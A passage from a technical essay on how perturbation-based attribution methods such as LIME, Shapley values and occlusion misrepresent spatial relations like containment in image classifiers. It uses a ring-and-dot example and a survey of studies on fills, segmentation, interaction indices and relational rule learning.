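Finer superpixels or a larger ring make this much worse. If the relation needs 20 superpixels, each random sample has about a one in a million chance of keeping them all visible, and a run of 1,000 samples has about a one in a thousand chance of including even one that does. The unaltered image is therefore almost always the only positive example. Every superpixel is visible in it, so the ring, the dot and the blank paper all get the same tiny score, apart from random variation.

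These figures apply to the software, which flips a coin for each superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues' paper instead describes picking the number of visible superpixels uniformly at random, then picking which ones. This produces many more samples with nearly everything visible. All eight superpixels are visible in one sample out of nine, and 20 superpixels in one out of 21. If all samples count equally, each ring piece scores 1/15 more than a blank patch, instead of 1/128.

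Kernel SHAP's weights have a similar effect because they are largest for very small and very large subsets. Excluding the two infinite weights, subsets with all eight superpixels visible carry 25% of the total weight in the 100-superpixel example, compared with 0.4% under LIME's coin flips and default kernel. Hiding half the image at random therefore destroys the relation in almost every sample, but other ways of hiding parts need not.

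### Containment and co-presence get the same map

A second detector checks only that all seven ring pieces and the dot are present, in any arrangement. It would output 1 even if the dot were outside the ring or the ring pieces were scattered over the page. On the original image, both this detector and the containment detector output 1 when all eight superpixels are visible and 0 when any are hidden.

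All the single-image methods in *Explaining by Removing* compute their scores only from u(S). If two detectors agree on every subset, each method must therefore give them the same map, identical to the last digit when the random samples are the same. Taking more samples, changing the kernel or replacing LIME with SHAP cannot separate the detectors, because they differ only on images in which something has moved, and hiding superpixels never moves anything.

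A second image with the dot outside the ring would be enough to tell the detectors apart, because the containment detector would output 0 and the co-presence detector would output 1. But comparing outputs doesn't require an attribution map.

### A detector that ignores gaps

Real networks rarely switch from 1 to 0 at the first missing piece. Suppose a third detector outputs 1 when the dot and at least four of the seven ring pieces are visible. It accepts rings with large gaps, so it doesn't test for containment.

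| Method | Closed ring required: dot | Closed ring required: ring piece | Any four pieces enough: dot | Any four pieces enough: ring piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| LIME, wide kernel | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.5 | 0.156 |

Occlusion gives the ring pieces a score of 0 for the tolerant detector, which ignores gaps, because any six pieces are enough for it to output 1. LIME, by contrast, gives each ring piece a score 20 times higher for the tolerant detector than for the one that requires a closed ring. LIME hides half the pieces on average, and the tolerant detector still outputs 1 in a quarter of the samples, so the linear model has many positive samples to fit.

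A highlighted ring in a LIME map is therefore poor evidence that a network checks whether the ring is closed. If the ring spans many superpixels, the map may even be evidence that it doesn't. Occlusion does better here, since a high score for every piece means that no piece can be missing. But like LIME, it can't show whether the network checks that the ring is closed or only that all the pieces are present.

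### The dot as evidence that it is not enclosed

Suppose instead that the detector tests for the absence of the relation, and outputs 1 if there is a dot that no closed ring encloses. For the same drawing it outputs 0, because the ring encloses the dot. But if the method hides even one piece of the ring and leaves the dot visible, the output becomes 1.

This detector's output equals a simple difference:

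(1 if the dot is visible) − (1 if all eight superpixels are visible)

Shapley values and LIME scores are both linear, which means that the scores for a difference of two functions are the differences of their scores. The first term alone gives the dot a score of 1 and everything else 0. Subtracting the scores for the containment detector gives:

| Method | Dot | Each ring piece | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
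| Occlusion | 0 | −1 | −7 |
| Shapley values | 7/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| LIME, wide kernel | 127/128 | −1/128 | 15/16 |

By the Shapley values, the dot is the strongest evidence that it is not enclosed, although it is enclosed. These values are correct averages over the orders in which the pieces can be uncovered. In most orders, the dot appears while the ring is still incomplete, and the output rises to 1. The output falls back to 0 when the last ring piece appears, so the ring pieces get negative scores. Reading the map as "dot for, ring against" is true of the detector, but the map doesn't show that the ring lowers the output only when it is complete and the dot is inside it.

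The LIME map is more misleading. Its scores of 0.992 for the dot and −0.008 for each ring piece are almost the same as those for a detector that responds only to a dot, yet that detector outputs 1 for this image, the opposite of the output being explained. The ring's scores would be too small to distinguish from the random variation in a normal run, and the default display omits negative scores.

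Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated that a linear model might fit badly. They note that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest measuring the fit on the samples and showing the result to the user. The software does so. It reports R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model accounts for, and also the linear model's prediction for the original image. With a wide kernel and many samples, these would be:

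| Detector | R² | Linear model's prediction for the original | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot inside a closed ring | 3% | 0.04 | 1 |
| Dot not enclosed | 98% | 0.96 | 0 |

For the containment detector, both figures reveal the failure. For the other detector, R² is nearly perfect because the complete ring and the dot are visible together in only 1 of 256 samples, yet the linear model is almost completely wrong about the original image, which it is supposed to explain. The prediction for the original image is therefore the more useful check. SHAP's local accuracy property guarantees that it passes this check, but its linear model can still be wrong about images with only some superpixels visible. When seven of the eight superpixels are visible, their Shapley values for the containment detector add up to 7/8, while the true output is 0.

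### Why no single score per part is right

Choosing a different formula for the scores would not remove the mismatch. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies functions that output 1 only if all their parts are present, as the containment detector does for this image. It defines the deletion error of a set of scores as the gap between the change in output when some parts are removed and the sum of those parts' scores. Removing any one part lowers the output by 1, so for the error to be zero, every score must be 1. But removing two parts also lowers the output by 1, so every pair of scores must add up to 1, and no set of scores can meet both conditions.

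You and colleagues' insertion error is the same comparison in the other direction, starting with everything hidden and making some parts visible. With eight parts there are 256 subsets, counting the empty one. These are the total errors over all of them if each part has the same score:

| Score of each part | Total deletion error | Total insertion error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (occlusion) | 769 | 1,023 |
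| 1/4 | 69 | 255 |
| 1/8 (Shapley values) | 127 | 127 |
| 1/128 (LIME, wide kernel) | 247 | 9 |
| 0 (a blank map) | 255 | 1 |

With eight parts, no choice of scores gets the total deletion error below 69. You et al. prove that such a lower bound exists for any number of parts. They compute the minimum for 2 to 20 parts and conjecture, from a fitted curve, that it grows exponentially. Most of that growth comes from the number of subsets, which doubles with every added part. Even with the best possible scores, the average error per removal is noticeable, though it falls from 0.27 with eight parts to 0.18 with 20.

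A map of zeros does well in the insertion column, although it contains no information about the ring or the dot. It makes only one mistake, because revealing any incomplete set of parts leaves the output at 0. You et al. prove that scores of zero always do this well for such functions. LIME's scores are close to zero, so they do well for the same reason.

Assigning one score to the group of eight as a whole would make every deletion error zero. Interaction indices similarly score sets of parts instead of individual parts.

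### When LIME's scores are meaningful

Garreau and Mardaoui drew a more favourable conclusion from the same mathematics. The shape detectors they studied output 1 if every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than a threshold. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel a score of 1 and all others 0, whatever the kernel width. If the shape spans several superpixels, those superpixels get equal scores and the rest get approximately 0. Garreau and Mardaoui argue that this makes sense because only the superpixels containing the shape are relevant.

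They also checked the formula on a handwritten digit divided into eight superpixels. Over five runs with 1,000 samples each, the scores agreed with the predicted values.

This defence applies to the ring example too. Hiding superpixels makes the containment detector behave like a shape detector whose shape is the ring plus the dot (with bright ink on a dark page, to match their definition). In the limit of many samples, the eight relevant superpixels get equal positive scores and the blank paper gets 0. These scores correctly identify which patches the output depends on.

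It remains correct in practice only with enough samples. Eight superpixels have 256 possible combinations, so 1,000 samples cover each about four times. With 100 superpixels, the random variation in a single score is about 0.004, half the size of the score itself. Garreau and Mardaoui's proof requires a number of samples that grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, and they acknowledge that this bound is poor when there are many superpixels. Because the proof covers the worst case, far fewer samples may be enough, but 1,000 are too few for the ring.

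The sizes of the scores are also hard to compare. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the importance as evenly divided among the superpixels. Each does get the same amount, but the total shrinks as the shape spans more superpixels, from 1 for two superpixels to ¾ for three and 1/16 for eight. They point out that a superpixel counts in full even if it contains only a sliver of the shape, so moving a superpixel's boundary slightly can halve every score.

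This matters when a network's output also depends on something other than the relation. Suppose a network adds 0.05 to its output if a small logo is visible in the corner, and 1 if the dot is inside the ring. The logo fits in one superpixel and gets a LIME score of 0.05, more than six times the score of any ring piece, although the relation contributes 20 times as much to the output. Shapley values correctly rank the ring pieces above the logo, with 0.125 for each piece and 0.05 for the logo.

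Finally, the defence requires that hiding a relevant superpixel switches the detector off, and the formula counts only superpixels for which the fill does this. By default, LIME fills a hidden superpixel with its own average colour, so a piece of the ring that is solid ink looks the same when hidden, and the ring stays closed. If all eight superpixels were solid ink, every LIME score would be zero.

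## What is painted over the hidden parts, and which neighbours are hidden together

Every pixel of an image must have a value, so an explanation method that works on pixels has to fill each superpixel it hides. The fill determines which relations disappear from the picture and which new ones appear. For example, hiding part of a ring of solid ink with LIME's default fill leaves the ring closed, whereas painting that part white would open it.

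### What each fill does to a ring

The table below is for a black ring around a black dot on a white page.

| Fill | Ring piece of solid ink | Ring piece with some paper in it | Blank patch between ring and dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | gap | gap | no change |
| Black | no change | ring gets thicker | dot joins the ring |
| Mid-grey | grey block bridges the gap | grey block bridges the gap | grey block touches both |
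| Own mean colour | no change | paler block bridges the gap | no change |
| Blur | softer edges | ring gets paler but usually stays closed | almost no change |
| Generated content | ring usually redrawn | ring usually redrawn | blank paper |

White is the only fill that reliably removes the relation without adding anything, and it works only because the page is white. A photograph has no colour that marks a region as empty. Blur can also create a relation by smearing ink across a narrow gap in a broken ring.

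The fills also form relations with each other. A 224-pixel image divided into 16-pixel patches has a 14 × 14 grid with 364 pairs of neighbouring patches. If a method hides each patch with probability ½, an average of 182 pairs have one hidden and one visible patch, and each of these adds a straight edge 16 pixels long. On average, four or five visible patches also have fill on all four sides, like the white pixel in the smallest ring.

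### Two exact networks and a grey patch

Whether a ring with a grey patch still counts as closed depends on the network. Villalobos and colleagues' two containment algorithms are both correct for every closed curve, but they aren't guaranteed to be correct for a curve with a patch over it. One test case is how each would label a white pixel in the middle of a patched ring one pixel thick.

The colouring network marks a pixel as outside if the number of marks on the pixel and its 4-neighbours exceeds 5X + ½, where X is 1 for ink and 0 for white. For mid-grey, X is ½ and the threshold is 3, so an unmarked grey pixel needs marks on all four of its neighbours. The marks therefore never spread into a grey patch, and the middle pixel stays "inside". If the patch is white, the marks spread through it and the middle pixel becomes "outside".

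The crossing-counting network adds each pixel to the one below it and subtracts 1. A pair of grey pixels gives 0, as does a pair of white ones, so filling a patch with either colour removes the crossing if the patch lies on the ray running right from the middle pixel. A patch elsewhere on the ring does not affect that ray.

These are the occlusion scores:

| Network | Fill | Ring piece on the ray | Every other ring piece |
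|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | white | 1 | 1 |
| Colouring | mid-grey | 0 | 0 |
| Counting crossings | white | 1 | 0 |
| Counting crossings | mid-grey | 1 | 0 |

Both networks compute the same relation on closed curves. The maps differ because hiding a piece produces a picture that isn't a closed curve, and the two networks handle such pictures differently. The scores correctly describe what each network does with the patched picture, but three of the four rows would mislead a reader who wants to know whether the network computes containment.

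### Missingness bias

Trained networks have the same problem with photographs. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. As the black area grew, the network's answers drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its answers were largely unrelated to the content. Using the dataset's average colour or random colours gave similar results. Blur caused less bias, but even fully blurred photographs were roughly recognisable.

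This bias carries over to LIME. Jain and colleagues computed explanations with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. They also blacked out the patches that each explanation ranked highest and measured how quickly the network's answer changed. It changed no faster with the network's own LIME explanation than with one made for a different network or with a random ranking.

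Crosswords and mazes suggest that the network was responding to the arrangement of the black squares. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found further evidence for this. They hid more and more of each photograph and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over the whole range, from nothing hidden to everything hidden:

| Parts and fill | Random parts first | Most important parts first |
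|---|---|---|
| Square patches, black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Square patches, grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Irregular superpixels, black | 0.395 | 0.124 |
| Square patches, layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

Hiding random square patches under a plain fill did more damage than hiding the most important ones first, which should have done the most. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the random patches are scattered and look like a maze, while the important ones usually lie next to each other and form one block. They also suspect that the sudden change of colour at a patch's border activates filters that respond to edges.

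Their remedy, layer masking, restores the expected order. It carries the mask through the network with the image and sets the hidden cells to zero at each layer, except in a margin next to the visible area. Cells in the margin get the average of their visible neighbours, so there is no sharp edge. The averaging also affects relations, because it extends whatever lies at the edge into the hidden area. If the hidden area covers part of a thick ring, the two cut ends grow towards each other.

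Transformers don't need a fill. When Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the hidden patches, most of a small vision transformer's predictions stayed the same, even with large parts of the picture missing. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so hiding a piece of a ring leaves a gap in the grid where the network has no information. These experiments tested object classification, so they don't show whether a transformer would treat such a ring as open or closed.

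Training also helps. ResNet-50 became much more robust after Jain and colleagues retrained it on images with half the patches blacked out. But an explanation of the retrained network may not apply to the original.

### When a changed answer is not a bias

A newer remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output scores. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision transformer that correctly classified a brain scan as "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out patches that did not contain the tumour. Their method, MCal, multiplies the vector of scores by a matrix and adds a constant vector. It learns both from pairs of intact and partly hidden images, so that the corrected answer for the hidden version matches the original answer for the intact one. In tests on medical images, text and tables, MCal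 reduced the bias and often did better than retraining, though retraining was best on the brain scans.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer before and after hiding, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

bias = Σ<sub>c</sub> p′(c) log (p′(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of intact images that the network assigns to class c, and p′(c) is the same share for partly hidden images. The measure assumes that hiding parts at random should leave these shares unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for a tumour that is still visible, but not for a relation that depends on many parts.

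Suppose the dot is inside the ring in half of a set of drawings, and a perfect containment detector needs all eight superpixels that make up the ring and the dot. After white paint covers a random half of each drawing, the detector outputs "inside" for only 1 in 512. The measured bias is 0.68, just below the maximum of 0.69 for two equally common classes. Yet every answer is correct for the altered drawing, because almost none of the altered drawings contains a dot inside a closed ring. MCal could rebalance the two answers, but it uses only the output scores, which are the same for almost all the altered drawings, wherever the dot was originally.

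### The outline of the hidden area

A fill can remove a region's content but keep its shape. If the superpixels follow the ink exactly and a method paints all seven ring pieces grey, the result is a grey ring that still encloses the dot.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak for tests that hide the highest-scoring pixels and then retrain the network. Let C be the class, M the mask of hidden pixels and x′ the image after filling. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and

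I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. If the fill colour occurs nowhere else, anyone can read the mask off the picture, so the last term is zero and the result includes all of the mask's information.

In their example of a directional relation, a classifier has to determine whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good attribution map marks the object. Hiding the marked pixels removes the object but leaves a patch on the same side, so a retrained classifier can still get the answer right. The test would then rate the map as poor, even though it correctly marked the object.

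Balasubramanian and Feizi measured a similar leak without retraining. They covered objects with masks that exactly matched their shapes, then cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. For sunglasses and obelisks, ResNet-50 kept much more of its accuracy under black or grey masks in the object's shape than under layer masking, because the shape of the mask is still good evidence of the object.

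### When a generator redraws the ring

An inpainter is a network that fills a hole in a picture with content that fits the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added one to occlusion, LIME and a third method that learns which pixels to hide. An earlier method, FIDO-CA, also used an inpainter with learned masks. In one of their
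 examples, covering part of a photographed freight car with a grey square lowered the class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. The probability fell less with the inpainter, because it completed the car.

They also covered the whole bird in 1,000 photographs and counted how often a classifier still got the species right:

| Fill | Correct |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
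| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

In Agarwal and Nguyen's tests, inpainting removed objects more effectively than blur or grey but less effectively than noise, although they conclude that it is more effective than the usual fills. Inpainting has the advantage of leaving no bird-shaped patch, but it works less well when most of the picture is missing. When they kept the bird and hid the background, the inpainter painted feathers and beaks into the background.

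For a relation, realism creates a dilemma. A hidden ring piece gets full credit if the fill is white and the ring opens, but none if a generator redraws the piece and the ring stays closed. The two fills answer different questions:

- **Plain fill:** what would the network output if this piece of ink were replaced with this particular colour?
- **Generated fill:** what would the network output, on average, for realistic pictures that match everything still visible?

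Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) state in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that the output should be an average over all possible contents of the hidden area, weighted by their probability given the rest of the image. If the ring is closed in 95% of realistic completions, the average output is 0.95 and the hidden piece gets an occlusion score of 0.05. The low score means that the piece was predictable from its surroundings, not that the network would tolerate a gap.

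The effect on the scores depends on how large a gap the generator can close. Suppose it redraws a single missing piece but leaves blank paper where two neighbouring pieces are missing, and also paints blank paper over the dot. The ring then stays closed for 29 of the 128 ways to hide some of its seven pieces, compared with only one under white fill. For the same containment detector, the scores become:

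| Method | White fill: dot | White fill: ring piece | Generator: dot | Generator: ring piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.358 | 0.092 |
| LIME, wide kernel | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.227 | 0.102 |

The generator lowers the ring pieces' occlusion scores to zero and raises their LIME scores 13-fold. This pattern resembles the white-fill scores of the tolerant detector that accepts any four ring pieces. So when the fill comes from a generator, a map with this pattern can mean either that the network ignores gaps or that the generator closed them.

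### Photorealistic fills in 2026

In *Inpainting Insights* (July 2026), Lindl, Chaves and Garreau gave LIME a newer inpainter, LaMa, and found that it often rebuilt what it was supposed to remove, as the older inpainter did with the freight car. In one photograph, a superpixel covered three rose hips but left thin rims of them visible, and LaMa redrew all three from the rims. Widening the mask by a few pixels hid the rims, and LaMa then painted background. Widening doesn't prevent this for a ring, because the hidden piece always has neighbours that show where the ring continues.

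Lindl and colleagues call their version of LIME LILI and compared it with standard LIME and with Agarwal and Nguyen's version, LIME-G:

| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Quality of explanation (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.70 | −1.82 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

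The distance in the first row compares a classifier's internal activity on real and altered photographs. By this measure, the older inpainter's pictures were less realistic than mean-colour patches. The quality score is based on cropping the photograph to the highlighted region, and it is better when the crop is small and the network still classifies it confidently. LILI's lead is small compared with the variation between the 100 photographs. It remains when the masks are widened by three pixels, but at eight pixels LILI did slightly worse than LIME-G.

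LILI did clearly better on a photograph of a plaster ("band-aid"), where it made LIME rank the plaster highest. Lindl and colleagues also tried eight simple fills, including black and several kinds of average colour, and none of them achieved this. A plaster painted in its own average colour still looks like a plaster, so mean colour fails here for the same reason it fails on solid ink.

They suggest that LILI is less stable than LIME because the content it paints over one superpixel depends on which others are missing. An object that spans two superpixels may disappear only when both are hidden. Credit for that object belongs to the pair, but LIME's linear model has to split it between the two superpixels.

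### Sampling neighbouring superpixels together

LIME chooses at random whether to hide each superpixel, independently of the others, so it rarely treats the parts of one object as a unit. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2020) proposes a change called MPS-LIME. It turns the superpixels into a graph, linking every two that share a border. It then lists all the cliques, which are groups whose members all border each other (single superpixels, linked pairs and triples). Each clique gives one sample, in which only its members are visible.

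MPS-LIME needs fewer samples than LIME. Fifty superpixels in one plane can form at most 336 such groups, while LIME usually takes 1,000 samples. On six photographs, the average running time fell from 237 to 123 seconds. The linear model also fitted better, with an R² of 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.35 to 0.74 for LIME. For four of the six photographs, LIME's linear model predicted a probability above 1 for the original image, while MPS-LIME's predictions were all within 0.02 of the true value.

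Six photographs are very few. The two sets of R² values also aren't directly comparable, because each R² describes the fit to that method's own samples. A superpixel surrounded by three others that all touch each other makes a clique of four, although Shi and colleagues state that a clique has at most three members.

MPS-LIME never shows more than three superpixels at once, which is a more serious problem for relations. The containment detector needs eight, so it would output 0 for every sample. The linear model would then fit the samples perfectly but be wrong about the original picture. Keeping neighbours together preserves adjacency within a small group but removes every relation that extends beyond the group.

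Hiding the same small groups instead of showing them would work better for the ring. Most of the picture would stay intact, and hiding two neighbouring ring pieces together could open a gap that the generator in the example above doesn't close.

### How the segmentation changes the explanation

The division into superpixels also determines which relations can break when superpixels are hidden. If one large superpixel contains the whole ring and the dot, the explanation assigns all the importance to that superpixel. That explanation is stable and easy to read, but it doesn't show what inside the superpixel mattered. Smaller superpixels can show more, but they split the ring and dot among several superpixels.

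Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared segmentation algorithms on microscope images of blood cells. A ResNet-50 had learned to detect malaria parasites, with 96.4% accuracy. For 85 correctly classified infected cells, the researchers measured how well LIME's highest-scoring superpixel overlapped with an area that people had marked as relevant. The overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area of the two:

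| Segmentation | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 |

The network was the same in every row, so the segmentation alone changed the explanation. But the researchers tuned the algorithms to maximise this overlap, and the overlap measures agreement with people, which doesn't prove that the network used the same area. Each cell had only one visible sign of infection, so the task involved no relation between separate parts.

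In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (September 2026), Telnoff, Boros and colleagues used scanned invoices, budgets and forms, which depend more on layout. They ran LIME with a black fill on a ResNet-50 and compared standard superpixels with boxes around the text and with regular grids. To test the explanations, they uncovered regions from most to least important (insertion) or hid them in that order (deletion), and averaged the network's output over all steps. A good explanation scores high on insertion and low on deletion.

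| Parts | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one part | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

The text boxes also exposed a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that gives away their class. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as most important in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five parts in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The code is small, and SLIC often merged it with the surrounding paper.

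Telnoff and colleagues argue that text boxes work better because they match the structure of a document. Some of the advantage may come from having fewer parts, since consistency fell steadily when they divided the rest of the page into finer grids. The last two rows of the table suggest another cause. They use the same text boxes and differ only in whether LIME can also hide the rest of the page. When it can, insertion drops from 0.764 to 0.179. With text boxes only, the blank paper and table lines apparently stay in place in every sample, so the network always receives the layout.

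*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user draw the superpixels by hand, because automatic ones sometimes combine two different objects. If one superpixel contained a dot and a bit of a ring, hiding it would remove both, and LIME couldn't separate their contributions. Hand-drawn superpixels avoid this, but the user has to know beforehand which objects might be related.

### Tests that rank explanation methods

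Researchers often choose between explanation methods with a pixel-flipping test, such as Telnoff and colleagues' deletion score. The test hides superpixels one by one in order of their scores and records the network's output. It also has to paint something over the hidden parts, and the choice of fill affects which method performs best.

Blücher and colleagues ran such tests in 40 versions, combining five fills, four numbers of superpixels and two ResNet-50s. The versions produced 17 different rankings of the same explanation methods when they hid the most influential parts first, and 23 when they hid the least influential first. When the test hides the most influential parts first, integrated gradients, a method based on the network's gradients, ranks first among three common methods if the fill comes from random training photographs and last if a generator paints it.

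To compare fills, Blücher and colleagues hid random superpixels and measured how much of the network's confidence in the original class remained. Changing the fill made the largest difference, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels. Telnoff and colleagues emphasise segmentation, but they used the same black fill throughout and measured the explanations instead of the network's confidence, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

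A diffusion-based generator kept the model's confidence highest, and Blücher and colleagues treat high confidence as a sign of a reliable fill. This criterion is doubtful for relations, because a generator that redraws every hidden piece of a ring would score perfectly even though the ring would stay closed throughout the test.

Subtracting the result for "most influential first" from the result for "least influential first" reduced the disagreement. This combined measure gave only 7 different rankings across the 40 versions, and those rankings differed mostly in the order of the low-ranked methods. Shapley values did best by this measure.

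The ring shows why it helps to hide patches in both orders, most influential first and least influential first. With white fill, hiding any ring piece lowers the detector's output to 0. A map that ranks one ring piece first and everything else at random therefore does as well as a perfect map when the most influential patches are hidden first. When the least influential are hidden first, the perfect map keeps the output at 1 until all 92 blank patches are hidden, while the mostly random map keeps it there for only 11 or 12 steps on average. But the combined measure, like the attribution maps themselves, can't distinguish a containment detector from a co-presence detector.

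None of these experiments directly measured how often attribution maps misreport containment or adjacency. They studied birds, tumours, parasites and invoices, and the scores for rings come from calculations on detectors with known rules. The experiments do confirm several steps of the argument in real networks: fills create patterns that change the output, generators redraw the content a method is meant to hide, and the choice of parts can move the decisive part far down the ranking.

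## Explanations that state relations, and how to test them

Interaction indices score sets of superpixels, so they can show that a ring and a dot matter only together, which a map with one score per superpixel cannot. Other methods put the relation into words, such as "the spout is right of the handle". But such a statement can be true of the picture even if the network never used the relation, so researchers have also built tests for which they know the right explanation in advance.

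### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Take two superpixels i and j and a set S that contains neither of them. As before, u(S) is the network's output when only the superpixels in S are visible. The interaction of i and j, given S, is

Δ<sub>ij</sub>(S) = u(S with i and j) − u(S with i) − u(S with j) + u(S)

This is zero if the two contributions simply add up. The pairwise Shapley interaction is a weighted average of this difference over all sets S:

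I<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! × Δ<sub>ij</sub>(S)

The weights make every size of S count equally.

Suppose the whole ring fits into one superpixel and the dot into another. A detector that needs both gives Δ = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for every S, so the interaction index is 1. A second network might instead add ½ for the ring and ½ for the dot. Each part has a Shapley value of ½ in both networks, but the second network's interaction index is 0.

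If the ring covers seven superpixels, Δ is 1 for a pair only when S contains the other six relevant superpixels. The index for each of the 28 pairs is then 1/7. For the tolerant detector, which needs the dot and any four ring pieces, a pair made up of the dot and a ring piece also scores 1/7, but a pair of ring pieces scores −1/42 because one can replace the other. Pair scores therefore help show whether every piece is necessary.

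They still don't determine how the detector works. Consider a function that adds 1/7 for every visible pair of the eight relevant superpixels and subtracts 3/8 for every visible one. It has the same Shapley values and pair scores as the containment detector, and the same output of 1 for the full image. If one ring piece is missing, however, its output is 0.375 and the containment detector's is 0. Telling them apart requires larger groups, and the cost of those rises steeply. The second column below gives the index for a group chosen from the eight relevant superpixels:

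| Group size | Index | Groups among 100 superpixels | Outputs needed per difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 4,950 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 3.9 million | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 186 billion | 256 |

If the relation needs 20 superpixels, a pair's index falls to 1/19, and computing a single difference for the whole group takes about a million network outputs. Even for pairs, averaging over 100 sets S for each of the 4,950 pairs takes almost two million runs of the network.

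Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, propose a measure that needs less computation. For a plain numerical output, it amounts to computing Δ once, with everything else in the image visible, and averaging over generated content for the hidden parts. The user can also choose whole regions instead of single superpixels. With white fill, choosing the ring and the dot as the two regions would give a score of 1 from only four outputs. But the user has to suspect beforehand that these regions are related, and the score still depends on the fill. If a generator redraws one missing ring piece but not two neighbouring ones, the score for two neighbouring pieces changes from 1 to −1.

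Like single scores, all these indices depend only on u(S), so for groups of any size they are identical for the containment detector and the co-presence detector. An interaction index can show that the ring and the dot matter jointly, but not that one has to enclose the other.

### From sufficient parts to relational rules

Another way to find a group is to search for a minimal sufficient set, meaning a set of superpixels that keeps the output high on its own but stops doing so if any member is removed. With white fill, the containment detector has one such set, which consists of all eight relevant superpixels. The tolerant detector has 35, each made up of the dot and four ring pieces.

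Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, search for sets of superpixels that keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred. They then name the superpixels by matching them to a few annotated images, and turn the names into rules such as "head above body" or "head adjacent to wing". On bird and car photographs, these rules covered more test images than rules that listed only the parts, but on ImageNet they covered fewer.

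"Above" was the most common relation in the rules. A bird's head is above its body in most photographs, so a rule with this relation will cover many images even if the network ignores how the parts are arranged. Blurring the background reveals which parts are sufficient, but the method derives the relation from the part labels afterwards and never changes it.

### How CoReX learns its rules

Finzel and colleagues start inside the network. Their method, CoReX, explains a convolutional network's answers on a whole set of images:

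1. Run the network on the images and sort them by its answers, such as "teapot" and "vase". The rules must reproduce these answers, including the wrong ones.
2. For each image, compute a relevance map for every filter in the last convolutional layer. CoReX passes the output score backwards as layer-wise relevance propagation does, but through one filter at a time. It treats each filter as a concept and drops those with little relevance.
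3. Fit polygons to the relevant pixels in each remaining map.
4. Compute the relations between the polygons. These include DE-9IM relations such as "touches" and "contains", directions such as "above", and whether two polygons are closer together than a set distance.
5. Pass the concepts and relations to an inductive logic programming system, which searches for rules that cover the images of one class and exclude those of the other.

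For the last step, Finzel and colleagues mainly used a system called Aleph. It picks one image from the target class, collects everything known about it into one very long rule, and looks for a shorter rule that covers more images of that class. It then sets aside the images that this rule covers and starts again with one of the rest. Their sample rule for teapots looks like this:

```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
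```

In words, image A shows a teapot if it contains a spout to the right of a handle and both have positive relevance for "teapot". This rule covers only teapots that face right, so the others need further rules. The program identifies concepts only by filter number. People supply the names "spout" and "handle" after looking at the regions where each filter is most relevant. The broadest rule the program learned for teapots was "concept 27 is above concept 311", which covered 97 of 161 images.

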